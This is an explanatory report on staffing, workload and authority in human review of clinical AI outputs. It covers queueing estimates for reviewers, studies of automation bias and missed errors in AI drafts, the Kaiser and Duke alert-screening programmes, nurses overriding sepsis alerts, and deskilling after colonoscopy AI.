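# Staffing, Incentives and Liability in the Human Oversight of Clinical AI

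## Working out how much time and how many staff the review needs

Checking AI output is clinical work, and a deployer (the hospital or clinic that puts the system into use) can estimate the workload before the system goes live. The estimate needs four quantities: how many AI outputs reach clinicians in a shift, how long a proper check takes, how much extra time an override takes (when a clinician rejects or changes the AI's recommendation), and how many hours the reviewers have.

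### The time budget

The count of outputs to review should include every output shown to a clinician, even those nobody acts on. At a large health system in New York City, where 75 staff had access to AI-drafted replies to patient messages, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got one. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). A manager who counted only the replies sent would have left most of the drafts out of the budget.

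For tools that flag findings, the count also depends on the product. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a comparison of chest X-ray systems in which the number of additional false positives ranged from 10 to 2,039. Another hospital's count is therefore a poor guide unless that hospital runs the same tool on similar patients. It is safer to get the count by running the chosen tool silently on the deployer's own cases for a few weeks.

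Clinicians in simulation studies took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted consultation note, according to *For the record* (2026), a review of AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and writes it up). At that rate, a doctor with 25 consultations a day needs nearly two hours for the notes alone. Primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (2024). That may be long enough to read a draft reply, but hardly long enough to open the patient's record and check the draft against it.

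Timing what clinicians already do can mislead, because their habits differ so much. *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) found in a survey that, among 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 41% correct nearly all of the notes and 16% correct a tenth or fewer. Yet 44% of the doctors find errors in between 10% and 30% of the documentation. A time budget based on the quickest doctors would allow for very little checking. It is better to time several clinicians who have the patient's record open and no patients waiting, and to include some complicated cases.

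Evidence on message drafts gives deployers little reason to subtract the time the AI is supposed to save from their staffing estimates. Researchers at New York University found that drafts cut response time by 7%, or about 20 seconds, a gain that reviewing and editing might cancel, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Across the 35 studies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026), clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly every draft before sending it, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. In a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 real conversations, drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details that doctors had to catch, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think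 like one* (2026).

In imaging, the order of work decides whether the AI replaces any reading time. In the English chest X-ray programme discussed later in this section under installation costs, radiologists and radiographers had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's. That order protects independent judgement, but each case then takes a full reading, a look at the AI result, and time to settle any disagreement. In a randomised trial covering 93,326 chest X-rays, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), found that the AI and the radiology report differed on 30.3% of films, and that expert review identified something actionable in 23.9% of those. For every 100 films, a department should therefore expect about 30 disagreements, about seven of them actionable. If each disagreement takes four minutes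 to settle, that adds two hours of radiologist time per 100 films.

The time estimate should count overrides separately, because they can take longer than agreement. A clinician who agrees with an alert can often just acknowledge it, but one who disagrees may have to recheck the underlying data, write down a reason, call a colleague and explain the disagreement to the patient. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls the effort of confirming or rejecting AI recommendations verification work and notes that conventional productivity measures often miss it. In inpatient and intensive care, it can mean dozens of alerts a shift, many of which require documentation regardless of their importance. Modi's article is a perspective piece and does not measure how long these steps take, so a deployer will have to time them locally. If the estimate omits overrides, it will be too low and clinicians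 will only have time to agree.

Suppose 50 AI outputs arrive every hour of an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes ten minutes. The 400 checks take 66.7 hours. If reviewers override one output in ten, and each override takes another ten minutes, the total rises to 73.3 hours. Nine reviewers working without breaks supply 72 hours, which is enough for the checks alone but not for the overrides as well.

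### Why a nearly full schedule produces queues

A budget that provides only enough reviewer hours to match the expected work is still too tight, because cases arrive unevenly, some take much longer than others, and reviewers cannot save idle time for a later rush. The Erlang C formula estimates the resulting delay. In *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, Xiao (2026) applies it to doctors on a consultation platform that receives 50 patients an hour. A doctor there takes ten minutes to work through a case independently, which is a reasonable estimate for a check in which the reviewer forms their own view.

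Let λ be the number of cases arriving per hour, μ the number one reviewer can finish per hour, and N the number of reviewers at work. The hours of review work that arrive each hour are then a = λ/μ, and utilisation, the share of the reviewers' time that incoming work takes up, is a/N. Two results follow, the probability C that a new case finds every reviewer busy and the average wait W, with B as a stepping stone:

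$$B=\frac{a^N}{N!}\cdot\frac{N}{N-a},\qquad C=\frac{B}{B+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}a^k/k!},\qquad W=\frac{C}{N\mu-\lambda}$$

Each term in the sum is a weight for the time when exactly k reviewers are busy, and B is the weight for the time when all of them are. C is B divided by the total weight, which gives the fraction of time that all reviewers are busy. The wait in hours is C divided by the team's spare capacity, which is the number of cases it could finish per hour minus the number that arrive per hour.

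With ten-minute checks, μ is 6. Nine reviewers can finish 54 cases an hour against 50 arriving, so they are 93% busy and have room for four more. C comes to 0.76, and 0.76 divided by 4 is 0.19 hours, or a little over 11 minutes. The same calculation for other staffing levels and check lengths, always with 50 cases an hour, gives:

| Reviewers | Minutes per check | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Average wait |
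|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 93% | 76% | 11.4 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 83% | 49% | 2.9 minutes |
| 11 | 10 | 76% | 30% | 1.1 minutes |
| 9 | 9 | 83% | 51% | 3.1 minutes |
| 9 | 8 | 74% | 31% | 1.1 minutes |
| 9 | 11 | 102% | all, in time | grows without limit |
| 10 | 11 | 92% | 72% | 9.5 minutes |
| 11 | 11 | 83% | 47% | 2.8 minutes |

Going from nine reviewers to ten adds 11% to the payroll and cuts the average wait by about three quarters. The share of cases that wait more than half an hour falls from about one in ten to about one in 300. The rows with eleven-minute checks match the budget above, in which one output in ten needs ten extra minutes. With checks that long, nine reviewers cannot keep up, and it takes eleven to bring the average wait under three minutes.

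The table also shows how understaffing turns into shallow review. Nine reviewers who each take a minute off every check get almost the same relief as if the employer had hired a tenth colleague, and two minutes off is worth two colleagues. Nobody has to order this. The queue is visible on the screen and shrinks within the hour, while an error that slips through a nine-minute check may surface months later or never. The employer faces a similar temptation on a larger scale. In Xiao's model a doctor who quickly confirms the AI's suggestion needs five minutes rather than ten, and at that speed five reviewers could handle all 50 cases with an average wait of under four minutes. Xiao assumes accuracy of 90% for quick confirmation and 95% for independent work, so the number of wrong diagnoses would double from 2.5 to 5 an hour. Those accuracy figures are inputs that Xiao chose, not measurements.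 (The model's other half, on who bears the liability, belongs with the comparison of gains and legal risk.)

The formula assumes that arrivals are random but steady through the day, that reviewers are interchangeable, and that they work without breaks. Real services have morning surges and lunch breaks, so waits will be longer than the table shows, and N must count only the reviewers at their screens, not everyone on the rota. Xiao finds that the chance of delay stays fairly modest below 80% utilisation and rises steeply above it, so 80% is a sensible planning ceiling for a team of about ten.

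Small teams need more spare capacity. One reviewer who receives five cases an hour and ten reviewers who share fifty are each busy 83% of the time, but cases wait an average of 50 minutes for the lone reviewer and three minutes for the team. This is a reason to pool review across clinics where the work allows it, perhaps in a dedicated team. A small practice that copies a large hospital's ratio of staff to cases risks much longer waits.

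### What speed and volume do to checking

The evidence on how much harm a shortened check does is less clear than the arithmetic. Biro and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline, because their study tested how well doctors check AI drafts without experimentally varying the time available. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and planted errors in four of the drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors as a misspelt drug name, outdated COVID-19 vaccine advice, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) that the draft treated as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. One doctor caught all four.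 The average participant missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, while 90% found the drafts trustworthy.

This small simulation could not show the effect of hurry because it did not compare hurried and unhurried groups. It is still useful because it gives planners reason to drop the assumption that review works by default and fails only under pressure. More than one in five of the drafts the doctors saw were faulty. Errors would be rarer with better drafts, and the researchers suspect that a run of sound drafts had already made the participants less vigilant.

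An invented detail can be easier to catch than an omission. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing by hand left out the same items more than half the time, which suggests that those items mattered little. To catch the ketoacidosis, a doctor had to notice what the draft lacked, and *For the record* also describes omissions as particularly hard to spot. If a tool mainly fails by leaving things out, reviewers need time to read the source material as well as the draft.

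The most direct test of time pressure is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round they faced a ten-second countdown for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. The study measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, by counting how often experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

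Those switches were equally common with and without time pressure, occurring in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition. But the mistaken estimates were further off with the countdown, missing the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Across all assessments, the experts also moved further towards the AI's number when short of time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

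Several things limit what a hospital can conclude from this. Nineteen cases on each side are too few to rule out a moderate effect on frequency, and the difference in size was not tested for significance. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often an expert gives in to wrong advice. The researchers also point out that a countdown is a different kind of pressure from a long worklist. The AI was a small image detector that gave highly accurate results on only about half of the images, which is a harder test of trust than a tool that is nearly always right.

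The same experiment also gives a reason to use AI under time pressure. Time pressure raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI, which was not a significant change. Hurried experts with a mediocre AI were therefore more accurate on average than unhurried experts without one. A department that looked only at average accuracy would miss a less favourable result on the 25% threshold, where the AI's advice overturned 38 correct judgements and corrected 29 wrong ones.

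Earlier research on time pressure had mixed results. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, lists time pressure and high workload as conditions in which people over-rely on automation, and a 2008 experiment that Rosbach and colleagues cite found more dependence under time limits, but a 2022 experiment found less. These studies tested other kinds of automation and are only background here, but they are a reason not to assume that hurried clinicians always defer more. Time pressure may instead make clinicians worse at noticing how large the machine's errors are.

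Radiology has a longer record of evidence on reading volume, mostly from radiologists reading scans themselves rather than checking an AI. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (2024) cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of omission errors by 25%, and a finding that errors increase significantly above 20 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis a day. In a survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift. It is plausible that faster reading causes more omissions, but the 25% figure is second-hand and should not be used as a multiplier in staffing calculations.

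Long shifts matter too. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025) summarises research in which radiologists' errors occurred on average nine hours into the shift and peaked between ten and twelve hours. The same review reports a small difference between day and night, with major discrepancies in CT angiography and MRI rising from 0.15% of daytime studies to 0.23% overnight. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) found no such rise at one hospital, where seniors corrected emergency reports slightly less often at night than by day, though the difference was not significant. The night radiologists there read 20 reports an hour rather than 26, and the hospital capped shifts at 12 hours and required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. An employer can control both workload and working hours, though the study cannot separate their effects.

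When reviewers have too little time per case, checking every case stops making sense to them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. That may be a sensible response to an impossible workload, but in a clinic it means that some outputs reach patients unreviewed. If so, the deployer should be the one to decide which.

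### The staff needed to install and run the system

The review is only part of the work. The best account of the rest is *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025). It is a study of the AI Diagnostic Fund, a £21 million NHS England programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 hospital trusts in 12 regional imaging networks. It covers ten of the networks between March and September 2024 and is based on 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents.

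The rollout took longer than planned. Contracts were due by November 2023 and clinical use from December, but in the three networks the researchers followed most closely, contracts were signed in March, May and September 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools, and by June 2025, 43 were. Much of the delay came from work that each trust had to repeat. Hospitals within one network often had different imaging software, so technicians had to connect the AI separately in each. Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection forms, and sometimes refused to process anyone else's. Clinicians sat on procurement panels, assessed hazards, tested the tool on old images and trained as "super users" to teach their colleagues.

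Dedicated project managers made a clear difference. Where a trust had none, its healthcare staff did the job on top of their daily work. The second phase of the evaluation found the same pattern. In an interview for Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), the health economist Kevin Herbert describes trusts that seconded IT specialists, data managers and sometimes clinicians into project management, either on top of their regular duties or in place of them. Using non-specialists sometimes delayed the launch. The recorded cost of implementation was modest for a radiology department, but Herbert warns that the records have notable gaps because trusts reconstructed the costs afterwards. Time that radiologists spend on the project reduces the time they have to read scans, even if it is missing from the accounts.

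The work continues after launch. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that some staff had missed their training because they could not find the time, and that some who attended still did not feel confident. The programme also required regular figures on the tool's effects, which meant linking data from systems that many trusts could not link automatically. Where a trust had dedicated data staff, clinicians did not have to do this themselves. A staffing plan should therefore budget separately for project management, IT, training time and data analysis, and should keep funding training time and data analysis for as long as the tool is in use.

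Whether this labour makes the service faster is still disputed. In Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'*, NHS England's lead for the programme says that turnaround for abnormal X-rays fell from about eight days to four. That is a before-and-after figure from the person in charge, and Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues note that some networks were changing their reporting systems at the same time, which reduced backlogs before the AI started. The randomised trial by Woznitza and colleagues is stronger evidence on a narrower question, whether moving AI-flagged films to the front of the queue speeds up diagnosis. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days both with and without prioritisation. Deployers should not count on a faster pathway to free up the hours that review needs.

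### Signs that review is understaffed

The clearest sign that clinicians aren't really checking is that they sign too quickly. Electronic record systems log when a clinician opens an item and when they sign it, and the New York message study relied on such logs. If careful colleagues need four or five minutes for a note and the log shows a median of 30 seconds, clinicians are signing most of the notes with little checking. The deployer has to use its own timings for this comparison, since a normal film and a complicated discharge summary need very different amounts of attention. Difficult cases also take longer to check, so near-identical times across easy and hard cases suggest that clinicians are routinely clicking through.

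A growing backlog is the other obvious sign of understaffing, and a small slowdown can cause one. If 50 cases arrive each hour and nine reviewers average 11 minutes per case instead of 10, they finish about 49 an hour and end an eight-hour shift about seven cases behind. When reviewers work through the backlog in the evenings, during breaks and on days off, managers do not see it. Missed training sessions and clinicians who run the AI project between patients also point to a shortage of staff time.

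A steady queue is weak evidence that there are enough reviewers, because they can keep it steady by checking less. On a dashboard that tracks only waiting times and throughput (the number of cases completed in a given time), this looks like good performance. To detect it, a deployer can plot the length of each check against the number of cases waiting at that moment, and do the same for edits and overrides. If all three fall whenever the queue lengthens, the reviewers are making up for a staff shortage by spending less time on checks. The deployer can then use seeded errors (known mistakes placed among the outputs without risk to patients) to find out how many faults the reviewers are missing.

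## Choosing the reviewers and giving them the authority and skill to disagree

An alert that a hospital patient may be getting worse can go directly to the treating clinician or to a dedicated team that screens it first. The treating clinician can see the patient immediately and knows things that aren't in the record, but also has other patients, and people who get many false alarms tend to start ignoring them. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) cites a study of an automated early-warning score in which clinicians complained of excessive alerts and ward nurses largely ignored the score. Intensive care admissions and hospital deaths did not change. A dedicated team can spare ward staff some of the false alarms, but its members may never see the patient and have to persuade someone who does.

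### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Escobar's study is about a dedicated team at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals. Its Advance Alert Monitor is a statistical model that recalculates each ward patient's risk every hour from vital signs, laboratory results, chronic illnesses and other data in the record. The model estimates the chance that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and sends an alert when that chance reaches 8%. At this threshold, it produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. It detects only 49% of deteriorations, so ward staff cannot assume that a patient without an alert is safe.

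Kaiser first showed the scores directly to clinicians, on a dashboard at two pilot hospitals starting in November 2013. When it extended the programme to the other 19 hospitals, between August 2016 and January 2019, it hid the scores from ward staff and sent the alerts to specially trained nurses who work remotely.

A remote nurse who receives an alert reads the patient's chart and, if the chart supports the alert, contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who attends to deteriorating patients. The two review the case together (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). The rapid response nurse then assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor. The doctor can start a rescue protocol, which may include a move to intensive care, or request an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse later checks the chart to confirm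 that these steps have happened. The rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient and act, and AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) reports compliance consistently above 90%.

This takes more nurses than the number of alerts would suggest. Paulson and colleagues report about 16,000 alerts a year, or about two a day for each hospital and fewer than two an hour for the remote team. Yet Kaiser decided that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses. If each works 40 hours a week, that is exactly enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times, with no allowance for holidays or sickness. Across 21 hospitals it comes to about 88 full-time posts, plus the remote team. These nurses have no regular patients, and between alerts they visit other high-risk patients. A single hospital could hardly justify a round-the-clock screener for two alerts a day,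 and Escobar concedes that the arrangement may not be feasible for many hospitals.

Because the rollout was staged, Escobar could compare patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals running the programme with patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that had not yet started it. The first group had 15,487 hospital stays and the second 28,462, including stays from the year before the first launch. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar estimates that the programme avoided three deaths for every 1,000 eligible ward patients. Ward patients who never triggered an alert died at about the same rate with or without the programme, so there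 is no sign that the extra attention to other patients harmed them.

The design cannot show how much of this the algorithm contributed, because each hospital got the model, remote nurses, round-the-clock rapid response nurses, staff training and new palliative care procedures together when it joined. Kaiser also did not randomise patients. It drew lots only for the order in which the first three hospitals joined, and scheduled the other 16 to suit its implementation teams. Escobar looked for changes in care that might explain the result and found no clinically significant difference in vital-sign checks, treatments or decisions about resuscitation, although fewer patients died without a palliative care referral. A broad change in hospital culture remains a possible explanation.

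An earlier randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar describes as more rigorous but much smaller, sent automated alerts to a rapid response team. Hospital stays became shorter, but intensive care admissions and hospital deaths did not change. A hospital that buys a prediction model without adding nurses therefore has little reason to expect Kaiser's result, and even adding a team does not guarantee it.

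Screening still leaves many false alarms for staff at the hospital. A patient who has just reached the 8% threshold has a 92% chance of not deteriorating in the next 12 hours. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. He says hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. The article does not name the system, but it is probably the Advance Alert Monitor. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its AI tools rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams. Mitchell's figure is one nurse's estimate, not a measurement, but it is a reason to keep the responders free of other patients, as Kaiser's programme intended.

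### The unplanned work of Duke's nurses

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina chose a similar arrangement for its emergency department, which receives about 80,000 visits a year. Its system, Sepsis Watch, went live in November 2018. Every hour a deep learning model estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within four hours. Rapid response nurses watch the results on a tablet from elsewhere in the hospital. If a patient is at high risk, a nurse reads the chart and phones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse makes sure that the standard tests and treatments follow.

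Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did. One doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to trigger a call from the nurse an hour later, about an infection the doctor already suspected. Doctors also reported that the model missed cases and raised false alarms for flare-ups of chronic lung disease. One described the calls as "completely disruptive to workflow", but several said the programme had made them more vigilant about sepsis.

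The calls were hard for the nurses as well. Doctors didn't know them, and some at first suspected that the calls had to do with lawsuits. A doctor in the middle of a resuscitation might be out of reach for an hour or two. Some nurses felt uneasy about judging a patient from a thin record and waited for more information before calling. One nurse learned to show knowledge of the case by opening each call with a detail from the chart, such as a test the doctor had already ordered. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer when doctors asked why the model had flagged a patient.

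*Repairing Innovation* uses the term "repair work" for mending the working relationships that a new system disrupts. It found that nurses did most of this work, which is often hidden and undervalued. The nurses kept track of the emergency team's schedules and asked doctors how they were to judge their mood, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. They also reversed the usual hierarchy by raising possible diagnoses with senior doctors for patients they had not seen themselves. Nobody had planned for this work. A deployer that sets up such a team should include time for calls, reminders and follow-up in the team's hours, and should introduce the nurses to the doctors before the first alert.

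The evidence that Sepsis Watch helped patients is weaker than Kaiser's. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system, states that since the launch the hospital has doubled its compliance with the national standard for the first three hours of sepsis care. It gives no comparison group, and compliance measures treatment, not survival. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls helped by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds, whatever the app predicted. As at Kaiser, the effect of the prediction is hard to separate from the effect of a nurse following up.

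Both organisations have continued this work. AHRQ's 2023 profile describes the Advance Alert Monitor as running in all 21 Kaiser hospitals, with several other health systems asking about it. Duke has since built a broader model that predicts deterioration in adults. It went live in May 2025 and, according to an April 2026 update from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, is spreading across the health system. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the Sepsis Watch model on patients from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. This kind of test checks the predictions, but a hospital would still need its own nurses and working relationships to act on them.

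The choice between the two arrangements depends largely on how early the warning comes. Kaiser's model predicts 12 hours ahead, so a three-hour response uses up at most a quarter of the warning time. Duke's predicts four hours ahead, and an hour or two spent trying to reach a doctor can use up half. An alert that calls for action within minutes has to go directly to the treating clinician, because relaying it through a remote team is too slow. Screening by a remote team makes more sense when the warning comes hours ahead, false alarms are common and several hospitals can share the team.

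### When a nurse disagrees with an alert

Whoever receives the alert also needs the authority to reject it. In a case Scientific American describes, the AI at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was directing the nurses on the shift, told Adam Hart, a nurse of 14 years, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

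This is Hart's account of one case, and the hospital declined to discuss it, saying only that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. Still, the weakness is easy to recognise: an alert triggered a protocol, the protocol led to an order, and a clinical objection looked like disobedience. The disagreement ended well because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The hospital could have avoided relying on chance by giving Hart the right to pause the order and a doctor to call.

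Employers have good reasons to use standard protocols. Sandhu cites research linking standard bundles of sepsis care to lower mortality, and reports that only 49% of patients in US hospitals receive appropriate care. Sepsis is hard to diagnose and treatment has to start quickly, so a hospital that leaves every step to individual judgement will treat some patients too late. A standard response also lets managers see whether staff acted. If nurses could dismiss alerts without giving a reason, the hospital would lose much of that benefit.

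Both sides can have most of what they want if the protocol requires an assessment but not a particular treatment. In Kaiser's programme, the rapid response nurse must assess the patient within three hours, but the doctor decides what to do. An unnecessary assessment wastes staff time, which is Mitchell's complaint, whereas unnecessary fluids could have directly harmed Hart's patient. Where a protocol must start a treatment automatically because delay is dangerous, it should list the conditions that stop the treatment, such as kidney failure for intravenous fluids, and let the bedside nurse apply them.

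Nurses' unions have focused on what hospitals do before they adopt an AI tool and on whether they have enough staff to deal with it. In the two years to early 2026, nurses in California and New York City demonstrated against unregulated algorithmic tools, arguing that hospitals were paying for AI while wards remained dangerously short of staff. Members of the New York State Nurses Association made the same complaint to the City Council in November 2025, and the union's president, Nancy Hagans, says hospitals sometimes bypass the safeguards that used to govern new medical technology. In mid-January 2026, about 15,000 of the city's hospital nurses were on strike over staffing and workplace protections.

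Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California and a representative of the California Nurses Association, used the union's contractual right to a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses asked how it would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe says that managers had few clear answers and treated the questions as resistance to technology. The sensor reported changes in vital signs without giving details, and she often responded to alarms and found no problem. After about a year, the hospital dropped the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

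The UC Davis clause gave nurses a hearing before the rollout but, as Beebe describes it, no power to decide. A right to discussion also doesn't settle what a nurse may do at the bedside when an alert looks wrong. A contract or hospital policy would need to let nurses pause an action prompted by an AI alert, specify which doctor will decide and how soon, and bar managers from punishing a reasoned refusal. It should also specify who takes over if that doctor is busy, given how long some of Duke's nurses had to wait. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians, who also described limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty when they use AI. The section on contracts, insurance and policy covers legal protection for clinicians who override AI.

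### How often physicians stop unsafe advice

Physicians already have formal authority to reject what an AI recommends. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians use that authority. They put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the physician could revise the doses. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two were dangerous because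 they called for far too much or too little of a drug.

In an experiment by Festor and colleagues, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% also includes cases in which a physician did not stop the unsafe advice but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. That is plausible, but senior physicians in the experiment let about one in six unsafe recommendations through.

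| | Under 5 years in intensive care | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the unsafe advice | 79% | 83% |
| Stopped it or asked for another opinion | 94% | 91% |
| Asked for another opinion, all cases | 70% | 28% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Junior physicians asked for help far more often, and when those requests are counted, they did about as well as their seniors. A department can therefore consider less experienced reviewers if a senior colleague is always available to them. If no senior is on duty at night, 79% is the junior figure to use for planning.

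The experiment shows that colleagues can also weaken a correct decision. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, a nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians held to their decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped the unsafe advice but then let it through. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and because the nurse followed a script, the experiment doesn't measure how often a real nurse would notice the danger first. But the two reversals do show why a reviewer should be able to stop an AI at once, without having to win an argument at the bedside. If a reviewer changes their mind under pressure, that is a good reason to call someone senior.

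The 83% is probably higher than a hospital should expect in ordinary work. The physicians had no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and a third of all recommendations were unsafe, which would put anyone on guard. They also had to commit to their own doses before they saw the AI's. In the study by Biro and colleagues, by contrast, doctors started from message drafts the AI had already written, and they missed most of the faulty ones. The tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the order of work, but it is consistent with the argument for having reviewers form their own view first.

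Explanations on the screen did not clearly help. The four kinds included the patient data that most influenced the recommendation and the recommendation's predicted effect on short-term mortality. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked the gaze of 19 of the physicians. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations against 704), but almost all the increase went to the recommendation itself. Festor and colleagues add that the physicians did not go back to the monitor or chart any more than usual to work out what was wrong. With 19 people, the study could have missed a real effect of the explanations. Explanations may still be useful for another purpose, since Duke's nurses needed something to tell a doctor who asked why the model had flagged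 a patient. But a deployer should not treat an explanation panel as a substitute for a second opinion.

### Keeping the skill to work without the AI

Reviewers can catch what an AI misses only if they can still do the work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of that skill among doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, in which software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026).

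Sánchez classes this finding as a signal, meaning it rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations. A before-and-after comparison has no group of doctors who carried on without AI, so it cannot show that their detection rate would have stayed level. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Once a clinic has AI, its doctors may also choose a different kind of patient to examine without it. The result also does not show how long such a loss lasts or whether practice reverses it.

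Hospitals may still have good reason to use the software even if the loss of skill is real. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and in 40.4% without it. A clinic that always uses the AI could therefore find more adenomas than it did before, even if its doctors' unaided skill declines. The loss matters when the software fails, when a doctor moves to a clinic without it, and when the AI overlooks something. Sánchez reports that people reading medical images were much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

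Before AI goes live, a department should record how well its clinicians perform without it, because it cannot recover that baseline later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, the department needs about 820 unassisted colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and another 820 from after. A department can collect that many over time, but an individual doctor seldom can, so a few poor months are weak evidence that a doctor has lost skill.

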